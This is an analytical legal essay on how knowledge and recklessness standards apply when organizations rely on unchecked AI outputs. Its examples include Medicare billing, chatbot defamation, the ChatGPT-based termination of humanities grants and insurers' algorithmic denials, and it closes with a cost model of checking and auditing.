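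The government's case against the health group Kaiser Permanente came closer. Gillespie describes an algorithm that searched patients' data for signs of cachexia, a severe wasting condition, and prompted doctors to add the diagnosis to their records, allegedly even when the evidence was insufficient. The government said Kaiser was reckless because it failed to respond to clear evidence of a high error rate, so it did not need to argue that using an algorithm was reckless in itself. The case seems to have ended without a trial, since Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that affiliates of an unnamed health care consortium agreed in January to pay $556 million over very similar allegations.

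No court seems to have decided whether submitting AI-suggested billing codes without checking them is reckless disregard under the False Claims Act. The nearest precedent may be *United States v. Krizek* (1997), which did not involve AI. A psychiatrist's wife billed the government for his sessions without finding out how long he had spent with each patient, and he never reviewed the bills. On some days the billed time approached 24 hours. The D.C. Circuit held that this was reckless disregard. A court would probably reach the same result if software produced equally absurd totals and nobody read them. *Krizek* would help a plaintiff much less if the totals looked ordinary.

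Because what the clinic knew matters so much, the outcome will often depend on its records. Billing systems typically log each suggestion, its confidence score, and what the coder did with it. Suppose the clinic audits 200 claims with the higher code and finds that the doctors' notes don't support 60 of them. A compliance officer emails the result to the billing manager. The log shows that two weeks later the manager lowered the confidence score needed for automatic submission from 95% to 80%. This would be very strong evidence of recklessness, because it shows that the manager was warned and carried on regardless.

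The same log could help a more careful clinic defend itself. Suppose the manager had instead stopped automatic submission of that code and told coders to read every note. The log would show that coders rejected many more suggestions than before, then fewer once the vendor had fixed the fault. If the clinic submitted some false claims in the meantime, it could use the log to show that it had taken the problem seriously and believed the remaining claims were sound.

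Override records are harder to interpret on their own. A coder who accepts 99% of suggestions may be working with an excellent system or may not be reading anything. Approval times help distinguish the two, because a coder who approves each claim in four seconds can't be reading the notes. Auditing the codes she accepted would help more.

McGuireWoods suggests that the government would also use the clinic's contract with its vendor. In these contracts, vendors often make the clinic solely responsible for compliance and decline to promise that the software is free of errors, so the clinic arguably had notice of the tool's limits before it submitted its first claim. This seems like weak evidence of recklessness, because almost all software comes with such terms and they give a clinic no more reason to doubt one claim than another. They are better evidence that the clinic couldn't reasonably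 expect the vendor to do its checking for it.

A clinic can end up worse off after an audit if it ignores the result. Gibson Dunn describes a psychiatric hospital operator that agreed in May 2026, with its founder and two executives, to pay $32 million over allegations that it kept Medicare payments its own consultants had identified as overpayments.

If a clinic keeps no logs and does no audits, a plaintiff has little evidence to prove awareness. This is the best argument for Gillespie's proposal that courts adopt an objective test for recklessness under the False Claims Act. A clinic could not then blame the algorithm for errors that the clinic should have known about. Gillespie also argues that this test would separate recklessness more clearly from deliberate ignorance, which would remain subjective. But Gillespie overstates the case in claiming that a subjective test would require actual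 knowledge that claims were false, because awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk is enough under the definition in *Supervalu*. The objective test would mainly catch clinics that never thought about accuracy, and courts would have to keep it from covering negligence, which is outside the Act.

### Notice of a false accusation

Defamation law uses an even more subjective test when the plaintiff is a public figure. Since *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), reckless disregard has meant that the publisher actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. Failing to investigate is not enough, so a newspaper that prints a rumor without checking it may be careless but not reckless if its editors believed the rumor.

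The Supreme Court limited this in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) by distinguishing an ordinary failure to investigate from the "purposeful avoidance of the truth". An Ohio newspaper had reported a woman's accusation that a candidate for judge offered her and her sister favors in return for help in damaging his opponent. The candidate gave the newspaper tapes of a relevant interview, but nobody there listened to them. The reporters also never spoke to the sister, who could have confirmed or denied the story. The Court upheld a verdict against the newspaper. When an editor deliberately avoids the evidence, that can show he already suspected the story was false.

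In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh applies this reasoning to chatbots. He accepts that a developer designing a model is very unlikely to know that it will defame a particular person, but the position changes when that person complains. In his example, a man tells the company that its chatbot has invented a federal prosecution against him and made up newspaper quotes to support it. A quick search would confirm this. If the company doesn't check, or checks and does nothing, it is at least reckless when the chatbot repeats the accusation.

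Volokh suggests that the company could, without retraining the model, keep a table of accusations it knows are false and have a filter compare each new answer with the table before the user sees it. The filter would block some harmless answers and miss some reworded accusations, but he would require only reasonable steps. He thinks a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam should have to prove that it can't recognize a named person in a sentence about embezzlement. He would not make the company investigate a real dispute, such as when the chatbot accurately reports what a credible newspaper said and the person insists the newspaper was wrong. Bookstores provide a precedent, since they can be liable once they learn that a particular book on their shelves is libelous.

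It is hard to decide how much notice is enough. Volokh says that ignoring a subject's denial is a textbook case of reckless disregard by a reporter. American courts have generally been more forgiving, because people accused of wrongdoing usually deny it, guilty or not. A bare complaint that "this is false" may therefore not create serious doubts. R.R.'s complaint is much stronger because it identifies exactly what the company needs to check, and the answer is a matter of fact.

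OpenAI had received no such notice in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Walters never asked for a correction before he sued, so he could rely only on the company's general awareness of errors, and the ruling does not affect Volokh's argument. The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta would have been a better test. Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and Starbuck said he had alerted the company months before he sued. The two sides settled in August 2025, and no American court appears to have ruled since on whether ignoring a specific complaint about a chatbot's output amounts to actual malice.

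If courts accept the argument, developers may be tempted to make complaining difficult. *Harte-Hanks* gives them some reason not to, since a company that closes its complaints inbox because it expects accurate complaints has avoided the truth as purposefully as a newspaper that chooses not to listen to the tapes. But a plaintiff would still have to show that somebody at the company doubted the statements about him, and a company that never invited complaints would be harder to hold liable.

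### Annual reports that nobody compared with the books

Companies also use AI to draft what they tell investors. A shareholder who sues for fraud under the main federal securities rule must prove scienter. The Supreme Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept some form of it. Under a common formula, a defendant is reckless if it departed extremely from ordinary care and knew of the danger of misleading investors, or if the danger was so obvious that it must have known.

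Suppose an AI system drafts a quarterly report stating that a software company loses 4% of its customers a year. The finance director's own dashboard shows 9%, and she signs the report without comparing the two. Shareholders would have a good argument that she was reckless, because she had ready access to the correct figure and customer losses matter to the share price. Their argument would be much weaker if the mistake were in a minor figure that nobody was tracking.

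Chief executives and finance directors of public companies must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement. An executive who signs an AI-drafted report without reading it makes her position worse, because she is also being dishonest about having reviewed it, much like the lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata v. Avianca*. No court seems to have ruled on an unchecked AI draft of this kind.

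A company's incentive to check AI output varies even within one document. For many forecasts, federal law protects the company unless the shareholder proves that it actually knew the forecast was false, so recklessness is not enough. But in the registration statement for a new share issue, the company is liable for even an innocent material misstatement, and not having read an AI draft is no defense.

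## When an organization may rely on an output without checking it

Organizations routinely act on other people's work without checking it, and the law often lets them, except under strict rules like the one for new share issues. A company that hasn't checked an AI output may want the same protection.

### A laboratory and a doctor's order

When a doctor orders a test for a Medicare patient, the laboratory normally runs it and bills Medicare without asking whether the patient needed it. Medicare pays only for tests that are "reasonable and necessary", so a claim for an unnecessary test is false. The False Claims Act requires that the laboratory submit the false claim knowingly for it to be liable, and the First Circuit considered when a laboratory does so in *US, ex rel. Omni Healthcare Inc. v. MD Spine Solutions LLC* (Thompson, 2025).

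MD Labs, a laboratory in Nevada, began selling a genetic test for urinary tract infections in 2017. The traditional test, which grows bacteria from a urine sample, takes one to three days. The genetic test is about a day faster but costs much more. OMNI, a medical practice in Florida, sent MD Labs nearly 600 orders between 2017 and 2019. It then sued MD Labs on the government's behalf, arguing that the genetic test was no better for patients and therefore unnecessary. OMNI's owner later admitted that he told his staff to order only the genetic test, even when a clinician asked for the traditional one, because he wanted a stronger fraud case. Nothing in the record suggested that MD Labs knew about this.

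The court ruled for MD Labs without a trial. It held that a laboratory can generally rely on a doctor's order to show that a test was necessary. Once the laboratory produces the order, the plaintiff can reach a jury only with evidence that would "rebut, discredit, or undermine" the order.

OMNI's best evidence was an email exchange between the two founders of MD Labs. One drafted a message telling Medicare's regional contractor that the new test paid laboratories quite well and that the payment system needed changing. The other replied that they should instead ask for guidance on medical necessity, and that he wanted to wait at least six months. They never contacted the contractor. The court saw no sign in this that either man thought the tests were unnecessary, and it noted that the laboratory's infectious disease doctor had told them the tests were important. It added that a general remark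 carries little weight against a particular doctor's order for a particular patient.

This reading is a little generous, since putting off a question about medical necessity while the money comes in looks somewhat like avoidance. But the Act requires awareness of a substantial risk that the claims are false, which is different from wanting guidance. The National Law Review's *First Circuit Holds That Labs Can Generally Rely on a Doctor's Order* (2026) advises laboratories to have clear procedures for documenting internal questions about tests, so that the government can't later use those questions as proof of knowledge. It also notes that the ruling binds only courts in the First Circuit.

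The protection has limits. A laboratory must look into an order that gives it reasonable suspicion, and it may not add tests the doctor didn't request. It also can't rely on the order if its own conduct made the test useless. In *United States v. Bertram*, a Sixth Circuit case that the court cited, the laboratory ran urine tests months after doctors ordered them. In another case, a judge refused to dismiss a suit alleging that a laboratory used false marketing and pre-printed forms to get doctors to order needless tests. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists warning signs that should prompt a call to the doctor, including unusually high volumes, contradictory requests and orders that look templated.

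A laboratory can be protected even if the doctor exercised no judgment. At OMNI, the owner's instruction had overridden some of the clinicians' choices, but MD Labs could see only that a doctor's office wanted the test. If a doctor signs an AI-drafted order without reading it, the laboratory is probably just as safe as long as it doesn't know, though the doctor would be in a much worse position.

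### Could an AI output take the place of the order?

Suppose MD Labs had installed its own AI system to read patients' records and choose their tests. (Medicare generally requires an order from the treating doctor, so claims for those tests would fail for that reason too.) If someone later showed that many of the tests were needless, MD Labs would want to point to the system's recommendations, as it pointed to OMNI's orders.

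One objection is that the system has no license to practice medicine. A license is some evidence of competence, but in OMNI's case it mattered more that the law leaves treatment decisions to doctors. The court stressed that laboratory technicians have neither the expertise nor the discretion to diagnose patients. The objection is weak for ordinary office work. Nobody needs a license to read an eviction file, so the tenant-screening company can't be faulted for using unlicensed software to do it, though it does need some other reason to trust the result.

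The AI system's lack of independence is a bigger problem. OMNI's clinicians could examine their patients, which a technician in Nevada could not do. MD Labs' AI system would work from records MD Labs already had and follow instructions it had written. If those instructions favored expensive tests, MD Labs would be in much the same position as the laboratory with the pre-printed forms, because it would have shaped the advice it claimed to rely on. The screening company can also check in a way that MD Labs could not, because anyone there can open a court file for $4.

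If courts let a deployer rely on its own AI system as freely as a laboratory relies on a doctor, there might be no one to hold liable for a mistake. When a laboratory relies on a doctor who orders needless tests, the government can still pursue the doctor. A model cannot be sued, and vendors often disclaim responsibility for its output in their contracts. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes to reduce this liability gap by giving developers their own duty of care. Under its "Reasonable Agent" standard, a system would have to verify the constraints on its task, disclose its uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user and keep logs that investigators can use. A deployer relying on such a system would be more like a client relying on a consultant, who can be sued for careless advice.

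A deployer can measure its AI system's error rate on cases with known answers, whereas few laboratories know how often a given doctor orders a needless test. A good result on the same kind of work is arguably a better reason to trust the system than a diploma is to trust a doctor. But the deployer then also knows how much risk it is taking, and after a bad result, like the screening company's in the county without dates of birth, it has no excuse for relying on the system there.

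Errors made by one system also tend to resemble each other. Twenty doctors who each order a few needless tests usually do so for different reasons, so one bad order reveals little about the rest. OMNI was an exception because all its orders for the genetic test followed from a single instruction by its owner. An AI system's outputs always share a source in this way, so a single well-founded complaint about one is a reason to check all the similar cases. The warning signs that Epstein Becker Green lists for doctors don't work well for AI, since high volume and templated wording are normal for software. A cluster of similar corrections would be a better sign.

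Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having a second model check the first. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of errors get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first and tends to miss the same errors, close to 5% could get past both.

An AI output shouldn't get the automatic weight that the First Circuit gave a doctor's order, at least when the organization relying on it chose and configured the system. A deployer that tested its system properly and honestly believed the results still has a good defense under the False Claims Act, but it has to produce its test results because it has no single document that will normally end the case before trial.

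### Reports that reach the boardroom

Company directors have an older and broader right to rely than the laboratory does. Section 141(e) of the corporation law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company selected the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

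The provision on experts covers "any other person", and an AI system isn't a person, so a director who asks a chatbot whether to approve a merger can't call it an expert under the statute. She might argue that an AI-generated analysis in the company's files is one of its "records", but a court could easily decide that the word means things like accounts and minutes. If the finance director presents the analysis as his own report, the board has a stronger case, because it is relying on an officer.

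That protection can fail if the officer hasn't read what he presents. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who hadn't read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that his talk was not a report the directors could rely on, and that they had been grossly negligent. An officer who forwards an AI-written analysis without reading it gives the board little more to rely on than Van Gorkom did.

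Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, directors who don't use it may no longer count as reasonably informed, and could lose the deference that courts usually give to business decisions. They also cite studies in which people struggled to combine AI advice with their own reasoning and tended to accept it completely, especially on questions involving a lot of numbers. The law may therefore push directors to use advice that they are bad at questioning. Helleringer and Möslein recommend training, which seems sensible but is not a complete solution.

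Section 141(e) protects directors from personal liability but wouldn't stop the government from suing the company over false claims. Its conditions are still a useful model for relying on AI outputs. The law could reasonably require a deployer to show that it chose its system with care, had grounds for thinking the system was good at the task, and relied on the output in good faith. A vendor's demonstration on clean sample data would rarely satisfy the second condition.

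### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a federal court in New York rejected an attempt to treat an AI system as a separate actor. In early April 2025, the government had terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the Endowment, a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives.

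Staff at the agency first rated grants made under President Biden for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few related subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office set up by Trump, took over. Both were in their twenties and had no experience with grants or with judging humanities work. Fox wanted to find more grants to cut among those staff had marked as unrelated to DEI.

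Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he later testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI on the grounds that the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also classified an edition of ancient Roman laws and a plan to digitize old Boston Pops concerts as DEI. The judge suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to call grants DEI. That was speculation, but the phrase "relate at all" in the prompt does make a yes more likely.

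Fox put the answers into the lists of grants to terminate. Nobody told the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare any grant whose explanation showed no real connection to DEI, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent out the termination notices, and DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived.

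When the grant holders sued, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. Judge McMahon saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the explanations. The government couldn't identify one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept the grant.

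In this constitutional case, McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's legal authority. She did not rule on scienter, because she didn't have to decide whether anyone knew that a classification was wrong. The government would have lost even if the classifications had been accurate. A careful reviewer would have saved the Dutch house grant, but Fox testified that ChatGPT was right to flag a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust, and terminating that grant was unconstitutional because he had cut it for its viewpoint. The lack of review mattered because it undermined the claim that ChatGPT's answers were only an intermediate step.

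Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's guide for companies about the case, concludes that nominal human involvement may offer only limited protection. That is a fair prediction of how judges will react to similar facts, but it goes further than the holding. A company sued under the False Claims Act couldn't disown what its AI system wrote, but the plaintiff would still have to prove what the company knew about it. The government appealed in July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* lists the case as ongoing.

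### Doctors who sign an algorithm's denials

Fox and Cavanaugh hardly claimed to review ChatGPT's answers. Health insurers say that qualified people make their decisions, but plaintiffs in two lawsuits dispute how much those people do.

The first concerns PxDx, a program at the insurer Cigna that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the program flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said its doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes this account and says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, that helps it pay doctors faster, but whether the program counts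 as AI doesn't affect whether anyone reviewed its results.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California that July, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The policyholders said their plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken this requirement by leaving the decision to an algorithm.

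The second lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving the hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors and disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is only a guide and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he kept two based on the insurance contract, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions.

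In both rulings, the court took the allegations as true, so neither ruling established how the insurers actually reviewed insurance claims. Like the humanities case, they also offer little guidance on scienter. The surviving legal claims against UnitedHealth, for example, depend on whether it delivered the human decision it had promised. A patient can prove that it didn't without showing that anyone knew a particular denial was wrong.

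The complaint against UnitedHealth also alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and calls this a 90% error rate. But the reversals don't establish an error rate for all denials, because the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, a reversal rate anywhere near this high is a clear red flag for an insurer, and one of the cheapest ways to investigate would be to reopen a random sample of the denials nobody appealed.

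### Telling genuine review from nominal review

A sign-off is useful only if the reviewer could have caught a wrong output. Simple arithmetic can often show whether she had time to. Suppose it takes four minutes to open a court file and compare it with a tenant report. Checking all 100,000 of the screening company's reports would take about 6,700 hours, the work of nearly four full-time employees. A single reviewer working 1,800 hours a year would have about 65 seconds for each report, so she couldn't check them all. The company could reasonably have her check a quarter of them properly, as long as it didn't tell landlords that a person reviews every report.

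More time does little for a reviewer who doesn't have the source material. Fox and Cavanaugh looked only at a spreadsheet's summary of each grant, so they would have learned very little even if they had spent an hour on each one. A reviewer who sees only the AI system's report is in the same position, because a report that attributes someone else's eviction to Maria Lopez can look normal. The reviewer needs the court file, and the company's logs should show whether the reviewer opened it.

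The reviewer also has to be able to understand what she finds. In OMNI's case, the technicians' lack of medical training was a reason not to expect them to question a doctor, but it would be a poor excuse for a company that had made them its reviewers. The competence she needs depends on the task. A careful clerk can compare two birth dates, but judging whether a patient is ready to leave a nursing home takes clinical training.

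McDonald knew enough to see that some of ChatGPT's explanations made no sense, and he objected to them, but he couldn't stop the terminations. A review is nominal if the reviewer can't change the result, however careful she is. Formal authority to change it may not be enough either. If UnitedHealth did discipline employees for departing from nH Predict, they had little practical power to disagree with it. A court could consider what happened to people who overrode the system and whether an override took one click or a page of justification.

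The best evidence of checking is usually a record of disagreements. Someone who properly checks 500 of the screening company's reports should reject about ten. Even if she catches only half of the errors, the chance that she would reject none is less than 1%. A perfect record of agreement is therefore suspicious unless the system is extremely accurate. This is why the government's failure to name one disagreement was damaging, especially with the Dutch house on the list. Courts can often reconstruct such records. In the humanities case, the government first produced only 27 documents, none about ChatGPT. After the judge ordered a fuller search, it produced roughly 3,700 more, including the prompts and answers.

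An organization can also fake disagreement, for instance by telling reviewers to reject one report in fifty, so planting errors is a more reliable test. The screening company could add 50 reports with known mistakes to a reviewer's ordinary work, without sending them to landlords, and count how many she catches. Her approval is some evidence that a report is accurate if she catches 45 of them. If she catches only three, her review is nominal, and the company would do better to give her fewer reports and access to the court files.

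## The argument that knowledge standards reward ignorance

A test in which a reviewer catches only three of 50 planted mistakes also creates a record that a plaintiff's lawyer would be delighted to find. People who think that knowledge standards reward ignorance expect companies to avoid such tests, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. Checking AI outputs costs money.
2. Checking tells an organization which of its outputs are wrong, or at least how many.
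3. An organization that knows its outputs are wrong is liable for them.
4. An organization that doesn't check avoids both the cost and the liability.
5. Therefore, organizations will not check.

Each premise is true in some cases, but whether the conclusion follows depends on the amounts of money involved. The argument also leaves out anything an organization gains from making fewer errors.

### The cost of one unchecked report

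Suppose a wrong tenant report does $100 of harm on average. Opening the court file costs $4, but the company can buy a quicker check for $1.50. In the quicker check, a program compares the report with a court index and a clerk looks at the doubtful matches. This catches 80% of errors, and correcting an error costs almost nothing.

Since 2% of reports are wrong, an unchecked report does an average of 2% × $100 = $2.00 of harm. The check misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.4% of checked reports are still wrong and the average harm falls to $0.40. With the $1.50 cost of the check, the total is $1.90, so society is 10 cents better off per report. Over a year, the company would spend $150,000 to prevent 1,600 wrong reports that would have done $160,000 of harm. Even if the $4 check caught every error, it would cost twice as much as the harm it prevented, so it would not be worthwhile for ordinary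 reports.

Shavell (2002) makes the same kind of comparison in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. In his example, an accident does 100 of harm and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected harm is 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care, so moderate care is best, although high care would prevent more accidents. An injurer who never has to pay for accidents takes no care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm as well as the care, and so chooses moderate care to minimize the total.

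Strict liability also gives the screening company a reason to check, since it pays $2.00 per report if it doesn't and $1.90 if it does. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the check was worth its cost. The check costs $1.50 and prevents $1.60 of harm, so a reasonable company would run it. A company that runs the check has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the errors the check misses, so its total cost is $1.50. Without the check, it would be negligent and pay $2.00.

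Under a rule that requires actual knowledge of the particular error, the company pays nothing if it doesn't check, because it doesn't know which reports are wrong. If it checks, it still owes no damages, because it corrects the errors it finds and doesn't know about the others. But checking costs $1.50, so the company won't do it.

The argument's conclusion about this rule is right, but its reasoning is partly wrong. The company skips the check because it costs $1.50 and saves the company nothing, not because the company fears what it would learn. It would do the same if there were no liability at all. If the check were free, the company would lose nothing by running it.

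### The chance of a recklessness finding

Many knowledge standards also cover recklessness, and some laws impose damages greater than the harm. Suppose the company would owe $300 for a wrong report, three times the harm, as under the False Claims Act. Let w be the chance that, when an unchecked report is wrong, a court finds the company reckless and makes it pay those damages. An unchecked report then costs the company an average of 2% × $300 × w, or $6w.

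If running the check fully protects the company from a recklessness finding, checking costs only $1.50. Checking saves the company money when $6w is greater than $1.50, which means w must exceed 25%.

But the check also leaves a record, which might show that the method misses a fifth of errors and that the company sold the reports anyway. In the worst case, this record makes the company certain to pay for every remaining error. Those errors affect 0.4% of reports, so they add an average of 0.4% × $300 = $1.20 per report. This brings the total cost of checking to $2.70 per report, so checking saves money only if w exceeds 45%.

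| Rule | Company's cost without checking | Company's cost with checking | Does it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $100 damages | $2.00 | $1.90 | Yes |
| Negligence, $100 damages | $2.00 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $1.50 | No |
| Recklessness, $300 damages, checking protects the company | $6w | $1.50 | If w is above 25% |
| Recklessness, $300 damages, missed errors always bring liability | $6w | $2.70 | If w is above 45% |

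In an intermediate case, an error that a check misses is exactly as likely to bring liability as an error in unchecked output. Checking then costs $1.50 + $1.20w, and the threshold is about 31%.

All three thresholds come from one formula. Let c be the cost of the check, e the error rate, D the damages for each wrong report, m the share of errors that the check misses, and v the chance that a missed error brings liability. Not checking costs eDw and checking costs c + meDv, so the company checks if

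w > c/(eD) + mv

Here c/(eD) is $1.50/$6, or 25%, and mv is at most 20%. If a wrong report did $1,000 of harm instead of $100, and damages rose to $3,000, c/(eD) would fall to 2.5%. The company would then check even if courts rarely found recklessness, as long as checking protected it from liability. But if missed errors always brought liability, the threshold would still be 22.5%. So when AI outputs can do a lot of harm, the price of checking them matters much less than how courts treat the record that checking leaves. A more accurate check would also help, because if it missed only 5% of errors, its record could add at most five percentage points to the threshold.

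The worst case is probably rare for a company that checks properly. After the check, 99.6% of the reports it sells are right, and a court would have trouble calling it reckless to sell them. In *Swafford*, for instance, RentGrow escaped liability for its first false report because it had tried to verify the conviction. The worst case fits a company that runs a test, gets a bad result and changes nothing, but that company saves the cost of acting on the result, so it is hardly being punished for diligence.

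The value of w is a bigger problem. An applicant has to discover that her report is wrong, sue and persuade a court that the company was reckless. If only one in five wronged applicants sued, w couldn't exceed 20%, even if every suit succeeded. Recklessness claims against RentGrow failed in both *McIntyre* and *Swafford*, so w is probably well below 25% for an ordinary tenant report.

Strict liability also gives companies less reason to check when some victims don't sue. Suppose that a share s of wronged applicants recover their full $100. The company pays $2.00s without checking and $1.50 + $0.40s with checking, so it checks only if s is above about 94%. Triple damages lower that threshold to about 31%. The comparison in the table therefore makes strict liability look more effective than it is, because it assumes that everyone who is harmed collects damages. In practice, a recklessness rule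 with high damages could easily produce more checking than strict liability with ordinary damages.

### Errors that cost money and errors that earn it

The usual reply to the argument is that companies will check anyway, because checking prevents harm and protects revenue. Preventing harm to applicants doesn't help a company's profits unless the company would otherwise have to pay for that harm. Protecting revenue can be a stronger incentive. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, gives the example of a company whose water heaters tend to fail. Customers who know this will pay less, so the company has a reason to fix the heaters even without liability. He adds that this works only if customers learn about the risk.

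The screening company's customers are landlords, but the people harmed by its errors are mostly applicants. A landlord who turns Maria Lopez away because of somebody else's eviction loses a good tenant but probably never discovers the mistake. Suppose each wrong report eventually costs the company $30 in lost business. The check prevents 1.6 errors per hundred reports, so it protects 48 cents of revenue per report, which is less than the $1.50 the check costs. If checking also protects the company from liability, though, that 48 cents lowers the threshold for w from 25% to 17%. Without any legal incentive, the check would pay for itself only if each error cost the company about $94.

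Sometimes the errors themselves bring in money. Take the clinic from the discussion of Medicare, which receives an average of $150 too much on 2% of its claims, or $3.00 per claim. A check that catches 80% of these errors makes the clinic give up $2.40 per claim, on top of the $1.50 for the check, for a total of $3.90. If the clinic owes triple damages of $450 for each overpaid claim, not checking costs an average of $9w. The clinic therefore checks only if w exceeds about 43%, even if checking protects it completely. (For claims this small, the Act's additional fines would reduce the threshold a lot.)

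The reply is strongest for errors that annoy paying customers, such as a chatbot giving them useless instructions. It is weak when strangers bear the harm, and it fails when the organization profits from its errors, as with health insurers' one-way chart reviews.

### Refusing a free audit

Unlike a check on every report, an audit prevents almost no harm by itself. It mainly produces knowledge, and that knowledge can leave the company worse off even when the audit is free.

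Suppose the company has never measured its errors, and a court would be 10% likely to make it pay for each wrong report. With damages of $300 and an actual error rate of 2%, that costs it an average of 60 cents per report. A free audit would reveal the error rate. If the company then sold its reports unchecked, the chance of liability would rise to 50% and the average cost to $3.00, so it would prefer to check every report for $1.50. That is 90 cents more than it was paying before the audit, so a company that thinks ahead will refuse the audit. The refusal saves it $90,000 a year and leaves 1,600 more applicants with false reports.

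In this version of the argument, knowledge itself discourages the audit. This depends on the company being much less likely to be held liable while it is ignorant. If refusing the audit raised the chance of liability above 25%, ignorance would cost more than $1.50 and the company would do better to accept. The rules on willful blindness and deliberate ignorance can have this effect, but only for a company that already suspects a problem.

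Economists have studied the same choice more generally by asking what an injurer gains from learning how dangerous its activity is before deciding how careful to be. Suppose the company knows only that its error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and a free audit would reveal which. The $1.50 check is worthwhile at 3%, where it prevents $2.40 of harm, but not at 1%, where it prevents 80 cents. Without the audit, the company must rely on the 2% average, at which the check is worthwhile.

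Under strict liability, the uninformed company checks everything and pays $1.90 per report. After an audit, it pays $1.00 if the error rate is 1% and $2.10 if the rate is 3%, for an average of $1.55, so the audit saves it 35 cents per report. Society gains the same amount, because the company pays for all the harm and all the care. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, two earlier articles reached this result, finding that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information. They are Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and Kaplow and Shavell (1992), *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*.

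Negligence liability can make companies want too much information, which is almost the opposite of rewarding ignorance. An uninformed company that wants to be safe from liability has to check every report, at $1.50 each. An informed one has to check only if the error rate turns out to be 3%, so it pays an average of 75 cents per report. The company would therefore pay up to 75 cents per report for an audit that is worth only 35 cents to society, because a company that has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that, under negligence, people seek too much legal advice about what they would properly be liable for.

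But the result changes if courts judge a company only by what it actually knew. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. At the average of 1.75%, a check would prevent $1.40 of harm but cost $1.50, so an uninformed company doesn't have to check and pays nothing. An audit would reveal the 3% rate half the time, and the company would then have to check, which would cost it 75 cents per report on average. Society would gain 45 cents per report from the audit, but the company would lose 75, so it stays ignorant.

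Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this the "actual information" rule. It is the closest of their rules to a knowledge standard, although their model concerns uncertainty about how much harm an accident will do rather than how often errors occur. They show that a company loses by informing itself if informed companies spend more on care, on average, than an uninformed one. Companies that dislike uncertainty may lose in other cases too. With possible error rates of 1% and 3%, the company would still gain from the audit under this rule, because the law already requires an uninformed company to check and a finding of 1% would release it from that duty. A statute that requires actual knowledge removes this benefit. It imposes no duty on an uninformed company, so a finding of 1% can't reduce what the company has to do.

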